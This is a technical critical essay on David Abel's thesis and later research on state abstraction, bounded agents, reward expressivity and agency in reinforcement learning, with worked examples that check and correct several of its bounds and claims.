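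A second version of the algorithm, which lets a state belong to several concepts with different probabilities, showed almost no improvement until β reached 1. Abel and colleagues suspect that its larger search space made the problem harder. A simpler explanation is that a single concept is optimal when β is below 1. DIBS did better in that range because it stopped before reaching the minimum of its own objective.

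They also show groupings with four, five and nine concepts at increasing values of β, all good enough to solve the task. (The values are 1, 2 and 20 in the text, but 2, 20 and 200 in a caption.) They attribute the extra concepts to weaker pressure to compress. But the published rule assigns each state using only the demonstrator's behaviour there, so apart from ties, squares with identical behaviour should always be grouped together. A demonstrator with one preferred move per square and a constant error rate has only four patterns of behaviour, too few to produce five or nine concepts. Either this demonstrator had more patterns, perhaps because it split its choice between equally good moves, or the program did something that isn't in the published rule.

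For a harder test, they trained a neural network to play the Atari game Breakout. The network compressed four consecutive screens into 25 numbers and chose an action from those. It learned over 2,000 episodes from another trained network, the demonstrator. Higher values of β brought its performance closer to the demonstrator's, though it levelled off below it. At β = 2,048 the 25 numbers preserved the position of the paddle and the shape of the remaining bricks much better than at β = 2.

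In their supplementary material, Abel and colleagues returned to Four Rooms with four tasks, whose goals were in different corners. They ran DIBS on each task and grouped two squares together only if DIBS had done so on all four. At β = 10, many squares ended up on their own. One would expect this loss of compression from the argument about environments, since an agent with more kinds of problem to solve needs more distinctions.

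The purpose of matching the demonstrator's actions is to match its value, and Abel and colleagues offer a proof that the first ensures the second. It limits the lost value to √(2k) × V_max, where k is the average KL divergence and V_max is the highest possible value, but this limit is too low. For example, a demonstrator that always presses a button with a reward of 1 has a value of 100 when γ is 0.99. An imitator presses the same button 99% of the time, and 1% of the time presses one that gives no reward and ends the game. The divergence is only 0.01 (in natural units), so the imitator should lose at most about 14, but it loses about 50. The proof doesn't account for how the chances of a fatal mistake add up over time. A correct limit needs a further factor of the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here and would make the limit too loose to be useful in this example. Without a general guarantee,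 the good results in Four Rooms are evidence only about that environment.

### The need for a good example

The demonstrator in Four Rooms already had an optimal policy for the full grid, so somebody had to solve the problem without the new concepts before the agent could find them. Abel's lemma about chess has the same difficulty.

The formula that DIBS minimises contains no reward, although Abel presents the method as drawing on both demonstrations and reward. Matt, the novice baker, is meant to learn from watching skilled bakers and from his own reward, such as whether the bread tasted good. But if every baker he watches uses too much salt, DIBS will give him the concepts he needs to do the same.

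The 2019 objective also gives little weight to rare dangers, because it averages over the states that the demonstrator visits, while value loss depends on the worst state. Skilled bakers seldom set fire to the kitchen, so a concept of fire would barely reduce Matt's average error, even though he is the person most likely to need it.

Abel and colleagues made the learner less dependent on the demonstrator by letting the learner's own policy determine which states it encountered. Over 100 trials, the learner's behaviour quickly came close to the demonstrator's when β was above 1. But the learner still needed a competent demonstrator, because the demonstrator's policy was its target.

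### Concepts for acting and concepts for planning

Abel first describes the second half of the trade-off as a need for accurate predictions, and a few pages later as a need to represent good behaviour. A set of concepts can meet one need without meeting the other. For example, if one room contains one coin and another contains ten, a demonstrator would pick up whatever is there in either room. DIBS therefore puts both rooms under the same concept, which works perfectly for copying the demonstrator. But an agent might also use the concept to plan, when choosing between taking three coins immediately and entering the room with one. If it gives the two rooms equal weight, it expects 5.5 coins from entering and wrongly gives up the three.

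Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the general results, which they had proved in 2006. They distinguish five kinds of grouping by what each preserves:

- the rewards and transitions;
- the values of all policies;
- the optimal value of every action;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action alone.

Planning with any of the first four abstractions yields an optimal policy, but planning or Q-learning with the last, which preserves only the best action, can yield a worse one. Walsh and colleagues give the example of a grid world whose states also include a colour and a counter. There, the last abstraction lets the agent ignore everything except its horizontal position. This is the greatest compression of the five, but standard planning methods then produce a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that adjust a policy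 directly may still work.

Abel and colleagues know these results and cite the harm to learning as a reason not to use one concept per action. Yet if the demonstrator is deterministic, their objective selects one concept per action whenever β is above 1. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the compressed model can represent only the policies it was trained on. Its method also uses the information bottleneck, but aims for an approximate bisimulation, a grouping of states that preserves rewards and transitions and can therefore be used to plan for new tasks.

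This is a serious problem for the thesis, since Abel argues for small sets of concepts on the grounds that they make planning and learning easier. Abel acknowledges in his conclusion that compactness does not always make learning easy, since some large problems are easy and some small ones are hard. Abel and colleagues also leave the effect of their groupings on learning to future work.

### Four objections and Abel's replies

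Abel considers the objection that his assumptions are as unrealistic as those of ideal rationality. He assumes a Markov world, discrete states and actions, and a fixed discount factor. He replies that every theory has to start with simplifications, and that several of these can be relaxed, for example by using average reward instead of discounting. The reply is reasonable, but he doesn't list his assumption of a demonstrator, which is harder to drop.

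Another objection is that the theory is impractical, because people can't choose their concepts at will and the ones they have are good enough for finding their way around a city or writing a letter. Abel answers that whether people can change their concepts is an empirical question, and that the theory is worth having if better concepts would help in at least some cases. Someone learning a new game or subject might benefit from working on the concepts first. This answer supports using the theory to improve people's concepts more than it supports blaming them for bad ones, which they may have been unable to avoid.

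The third objection concerns the size of a concept, for which Abel lists three possible measures: the number of propositions needed to describe the relevant states, the number of groups, and the number of bits needed to write down the mapping from states to groups. Critics may say that none has a useful counterpart in human minds. Abel replies that all three roughly track what people mean by the size of a concept, and that psychology can refine them. But the measures can differ greatly for the same concept. If a row of 1,000 squares is divided into its left and right halves, a few words describe the mapping. If it is divided into two equal groups in a random pattern, writing down the mapping takes nearly 1,000 bits, which matters for an agent with little memory. Yet both divisions have two groups, and if all the squares are equally likely, both have an entropy of 1 bit, which is the quantity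 DIBS measures.

Finally, the method requires somebody to fix β in advance. Abel complains that the two quantities β balances have different units. That is true of the number of concepts and the lost value, but in the substitute objective both are in bits. He grants that choosing β is a real limitation and hopes that research on metareasoning will supply a method. His own framework suggests one, which is to limit the number of bits an agent can use for its concepts and have it choose the most accurate set that fits, so that the limit replaces β. Abel proposed limits on memory and computation earlier in the thesis, but he does not use them here.

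### Putting a price on decisions instead

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, whose work inspired this part of the thesis, apply the idea of an information cost to behaviour itself. As Abel describes their approach, an agent starts with a prior tendency to act in certain ways and pays for departing from it. It maximises

E[U] − λ × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where U is utility, p₀ is the prior over actions, p is the new behaviour and λ is the price of information. The solution is to choose each action with probability proportional to p₀(a) × exp(U(a)/λ). With two actions worth 1 and 0 and no initial preference, an agent facing a price of 1 picks the better action 73% of the time. If the price falls to 0.25, it does so 98% of the time.

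Because the formula includes utility, the agent needs no demonstrator, but it does need a way to estimate utility. Abel regards the two approaches as complementary, because Ortega and Braun's measures the resources that decisions require and his measures those required by the concepts behind the decisions. Abel and colleagues draw the same contrast with the work of Jonathan Rubin, Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby, who in 2012 computed policies that trade reward against information in a sequence of decisions.

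Dilip Arumugam, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later worked with Benjamin Van Roy on learners of limited capacity that have no expert to copy. Here the rate is how much the agent must learn about its environment, and the distortion reflects the reward it loses by settling for behaviour that is good enough. The agent uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to decide what is worth learning, and revises that decision as evidence comes in. However, the agent compresses its learning target, and this does not produce the grouping of states that Abel needs for an account of concepts.

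## Bounded agents and agency in Abel's later work

Abel finished his doctorate in 2020, a year after the thesis, and then joined DeepMind. His later papers return to four subjects from the thesis: concepts, limits, reward and agency. The connection is closest for concepts and loosest for agency.

### A third condition on good concepts

In his doctoral dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel argues that a good abstraction should be easy to find, make planning or learning faster, and still allow near-optimal behaviour. The first condition is new, while the second and third correspond to SmallConcepts and ActionableConcepts in the master's thesis. Abel measures near-optimality with the same formula for value loss in both works.

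Abel shows that meeting any two of these conditions is trivial:

- Treating the whole world as one state with one action takes no work and makes planning trivial, but the agent behaves badly.
- Leaving the world as it is takes no work and loses no value, but saves no time.
- An agent that has already solved the problem can group states by their best action. This gives it few concepts and good behaviour, but only after it has done the work that the concepts were supposed to save.

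An agent that solves the problem beforehand therefore meets both of the thesis's requirements. That is how Abel proved his lemma about chess, and by the standard of the dissertation it no longer counts as finding good concepts. (His proof for this case contains a slip. He says that planning with states grouped by their best action gives an optimal policy, but the results that Walsh and colleagues summarise show that it can give a worse one. Grouping states by both the best action and its value repairs the proof, at the price of more groups.)

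The dissertation's main guarantee for state concepts replaces equality with similarity. Let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent groups two states only if their Q\* values differ by at most ε for every action, and then plans as though each group were a single state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most

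2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy. The proof has three steps:

1. Treating similar states as one shifts each action's value by up to ε. The error recurs at every later step, discounted by γ, so the total is at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The action that looks best to the agent may be overrated by that much and the truly best one underrated by as much, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
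3. Losing that amount at every step, again with discounting, adds up to the bound.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a highest possible value of 10. With γ at 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 200, which exceeds the highest possible value of 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is reduced below 0.005.

The thesis defines value loss by the best policy that an agent could express in its concepts. The new bound covers the policy that the agent finds when it plans with those concepts, which is what a limited agent needs. An agent that knew Q\* would not need to plan, but Abel also proves a bound for grouping states with similar rewards and transitions, which requires only a model of the world. That bound is looser and grows with the number of groups.

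The thesis relied on other people's methods for action concepts. The dissertation ties each option to a state concept, which is a group of states. The option can start in any state in the group and runs until the agent leaves the group. Abel proves that if a set of concepts has a value loss of at most η, at least one available option in every state is within η of the best. He also shows that concepts can be stacked in levels, from muscle movements up to errands, with a loss that grows only in proportion to the number of levels. This holds if values stay roughly consistent from one level to the next and each level can still express nearly the best policy of the level below.

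An experiment in the Four Rooms grid shows that options can meet one of the thesis's two requirements without meeting the other. Abel treated each room as one state concept, computed options that preserved value, and gave them to four learning algorithms with budgets of between 100 and 1,000,000 interactions. With one option per room, all four found a near-optimal policy even on a small budget, because they had only one option to choose in each room. When he added more options, every set still preserved value, but the algorithms found worse policies on the same budget. With randomly chosen options, a million interactions were not enough to find a near-optimal policy. Abel computed the options by dynamic programming, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could find them easily.

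Abel's dissertation cites the thesis in its concluding chapter, where he argues that if the world follows simple laws, a limited agent with a simple model can do more useful computation at each step and is likely to predict better. He adds, "I expand on this argument in detail elsewhere". Abel makes the point about saving computation in the thesis's argument from planning.

Abel also worked with the psychologist Mark Ho on how people simplify problems. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises the resulting theory, in which people build a temporary model of a task and trade the model's complexity against the value of the plans it supports. For example, someone driving across a familiar town leaves bike paths out of their model because including them would not change the route. This is the same trade-off as in the thesis, applied to human planners.

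### From the world's state to the agent's

The thesis proposed to cap an agent's memory at M bits and its thinking at N steps per decision, but it kept the MDP, in which a policy reads off the full state of the world. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, drop the world's state altogether. For them, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation, given the agent's next action and everything it has done and observed so far. A bounded agent consists of

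- a finite set S of internal states;
- a starting state s₀;
- an update rule u, which gives the next internal state: s_t = u(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t);
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in the current internal state.

Here a_{t−1} is the agent's last action and o_t is its latest observation. The internal state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as its memories and the weights of its neural network.

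In the example of the tiger behind the closed door, an agent following an MDP policy would need to know which room it was dealing with. A bounded agent can act with only three internal states: "haven't listened", "heard a growl" and "heard nothing". Its policy is to listen in the first, run in the second and enter in the third. The agent may still be wrong about the tiger, but it can always carry out this policy.

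The definition also improves on the thesis's defence of the Markov assumption, which was that recent history can be added to the state. An agent that remembers its last five observations needs many internal states, yet it forgets a growl it heard six steps ago. An agent that remembers only whether it has ever heard a growl needs only two internal states. Each internal state is in effect a state concept, but it groups histories instead of states of the world.

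The paper's main question is when such an agent has converged, meaning it has finished changing. If the world's state is known, one can check whether the agent's behaviour in each state has stopped changing. For cases where the state is unknown, Abel and colleagues offer two accounts of convergence, one based on behaviour and one on performance.

For behaviour, they ask how few internal states are enough to reproduce everything the agent might do from now on. For example, an agent might have two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. It pulls the left lever once. If the reward is 1, it pulls left forever; if not, it pulls right forever. It needs three internal states at the start, but only one after the first pull, because from then on it keeps pulling the same lever. Behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall.

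The number of states needed is a whole number that never rises, so every bounded agent eventually converges in this sense. An agent that alternates between the levers forever always needs two states, so it has converged from the start. An agent can therefore converge without settling on one action, and an action it does settle on need not be a good one.

For performance, they compare the agent's expected future reward on different visits to the same internal state. The largest difference is called the distortion. In the example it is zero, because once the agent has settled on the left lever, its expected future reward is the same on every visit. Suppose instead that the left lever pays 1 on every second pull and the agent, which has only one internal state, always pulls it. With γ at 0.9, its expected future reward is 5.26 before a pull that pays and 4.74 before one that doesn't, so the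 distortion stays at about 0.53. If the agent remembered whether the last pull had paid, the distortion would be zero even though it behaved the same way.

This case shows that the paper defines the convergence of performance ambiguously. The abstract says that performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's internal state changes, and by that definition the one-state agent never converges. Elsewhere in the paper, performance has converged once the distortion stops falling, so the same agent has converged from the beginning.

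The definition covers limits on memory well. An agent with M bits has at most 2 to the power of M internal states, so the thesis's cap on memory becomes a cap on the size of S. The finite set of possible observations likewise limits what the agent can observe at once. But the definition doesn't limit computing time, so it has no counterpart to the thesis's N steps per decision or the thesis's difficulty in saying what a step is. The update rule and the policy can be any functions, however long they take to compute. A machine that stored the best move for every chess position would be a bounded agent, and it would choose moves without having to work them out. The definition also doesn't count the space needed to store the update rule and the policy.

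The paper does contain something that the thesis lacked. It defines the reinforcement learning problem as finding the agent with the highest performance among a given set of agents:

argmax v(λ, e), over all agents λ in Λ

where e is the environment, v is performance and Λ is the set of agents under consideration. If Λ contains only agents with at most n internal states, this is a standard of bounded optimality for memory, similar to Russell and Subramanian's. Abel and colleagues cite their work, along with the writings of Simon, Cherniak and Gigerenzer that the thesis had reviewed, though not the thesis itself.

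Russell and Subramanian average over a range of environments, but here the environment is fixed. If the right-hand lever happens to be the better one, the best agent always pulls it, without ever having found out why. Judging a person by that standard would mean blaming them for not guessing correctly. Averaging over environments prevents this, because an agent that must do well with many pairs of levers has to try them.

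### What a reward can express

In the thesis, Abel treated a goal as a statement about the current state of affairs, such as "I am at the airport on time", and claimed that any such goal can become a reward of 1 or 0. He repeated the claim in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, where he also assumed the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. He noted that the hypothesis deserved a more thorough philosophical treatment.

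Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues began that treatment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). As Abel and Ho explain, the paper describes a task by dividing all deterministic policies into good and bad ones. A reward function expresses the task if every good policy has a higher value from the starting state than every bad policy. The reward must be Markov, so it can't depend on the agent's earlier history. The paper proves that some tasks have no such reward function.

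A simple example is a driver who passes through two villages, one after the other. Driving on the left is fine and so is driving on the right, provided the driver keeps to the same side in both. The good policies are left–left (LL) and right–right (RR), and the bad ones are left–right (LR) and right–left (RL). If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two villages, the value of LL is r₁(L) + γr₂(L), and similarly for the others. Adding them in pairs gives

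V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The two good policies therefore can't both be worth more than the two bad ones, whatever the rewards are.

Abel and Ho's informal version of the theorem, that every finite world contains a task like this, is too strong. In a world with only one state, rewarding the good actions is always enough. The driver's case shows that some worlds do contain such a task, which is enough to disprove the general claim that rewards can express every task.

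The result is compatible with what the thesis says about goals. If a goal is a condition on the current state, Abel's recipe still supplies a Markov reward for it. "Keep to the same side" is not such a condition, because whether driving on the left in the second village is right depends on what the driver did in the first. The result refutes the broader claim that rewards can capture every task one might set an agent, including those that constrain its behaviour as a whole. Even the driver's task becomes expressible if the state records which side the driver used last, since the reward can then be 1 for a match. The thesis defended the Markov assumption in the same way, by adding information to the state, and doing so takes memory here too.

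The recipe has another weakness, which the theorem doesn't address. Turning a goal into a reward also fixes how much certainty the agent will give up for speed. Suppose a short cut to the airport takes one step but works only 80% of the time, and otherwise leaves the agent stranded. The main road takes five steps and always works, and both routes are fast enough to arrive on time. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the short cut has a value of 0.8 and the main road 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent takes the short cut, although the goal was only to arrive on time. With γ at 0.99, it takes the main road.

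In 2023, Abel joined Michael Bowling, John Martin and Dabney in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which identifies the conditions under which a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences. By Abel and Ho's account, the preferences must satisfy the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility, and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth in effect requires that delaying two outcomes by one step, with the same experience in the meantime, multiplies the difference in their values by the discount factor γ, which can vary from one experience to another. Abel had assumed the reward hypothesis in 2020 without stating these conditions.

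Abel and Ho compare rewards to sentences and preferences over policies to what the sentences mean. Two different reward functions can express the same preferences, just as a sentence can mean the same thing in the active and passive voice. A small change to a reward function can also change the preferences it expresses. For example, if a runner training for a marathon gets a reward for beating the previous day's time, the best strategy is to get slower and faster again indefinitely, unless slowing down carries a matching penalty.

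They also list ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward. One is Simon's satisficing, which means looking for a good enough option instead of the best one. They describe its computational advantages as unknown. The thesis took up Simon's problem but measured success by reward maximisation, a choice Abel made without much argument and that this list reopens. *The syntax and semantics of goals* does not cite the thesis, but it develops the same formal question of how goals relate to rewards.

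### What counts as an agent

The thesis defines an agent as "an entity that chooses among competing outcomes". This was enough for Abel's purpose, because he was asking how agents should reason and could assume that people, animals and robots are agents. The definition is not much help in deciding whether something else is an agent, because it leaves open what counts as choosing. The 2023 paper's definition is more precise but even more permissive. It counts any function from histories to probabilities of actions as an agent, including one that does the same thing whatever happens.

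Abel now says he is interested in better defining the main concepts of AI, including learning, agency and goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), he, Ho and Anna Harutyunyan criticise their field for modelling environments more carefully than agents, treating learning as finding a solution instead of as continual adaptation, and accepting the reward hypothesis. They recommend giving up the first two habits and taking a more qualified view of the reward hypothesis. All three appear in the thesis, which models the world as an MDP, measures learners by how soon they approach an optimal policy, and treats goals as rewards.

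*Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by Abel and fifteen co-authors, defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that one can judge whether a system has this capacity only relative to a frame of reference. Earlier writers had considered certain properties essential to agency, such as being an individual separate from its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having goals and adapting. Abel and his co-authors argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a prior choice. To say that a thermostat acts on a room, for example, one must first decide where the thermostat ends and the room begins.

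The same group's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from a minimal description of an agent as something that is influenced by past observations and acts to influence future ones. The existing concept of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. The group defines plasticity as the reverse, how much observations can affect what the agent does, and measures both in bits with the same formula. An agent that ignores its observations has no plasticity, while one that sees a fair coin toss at each step and copies the result has one bit per step. The main result is that plasticity and empowerment are in tension, so designers may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

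These papers resemble the thesis in subject more than in method. The thesis is about how well an agent chooses given its limits, while the later papers are about what makes something an agent and to what degree. An entity that had senses but ignored them when choosing its actions could still be a physical agent by the thesis's definition. Its plasticity would be zero, though, so it would lack half of what the 2025 paper requires of an agent.

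The resource limits in the thesis are also frame-dependent. If a person with a poor memory keeps a notebook, it can be counted as part of the agent, which adds to the M bits of memory, or as part of the world, which leaves the agent with little memory but a way to look things up. The person behaves the same way in both descriptions, but the resource limit differs, and so does the best that an agent with that limit could have done. If the person forgets an appointment and never checks the notebook, the answer to whether they were at fault or had run out of resources may depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and world.
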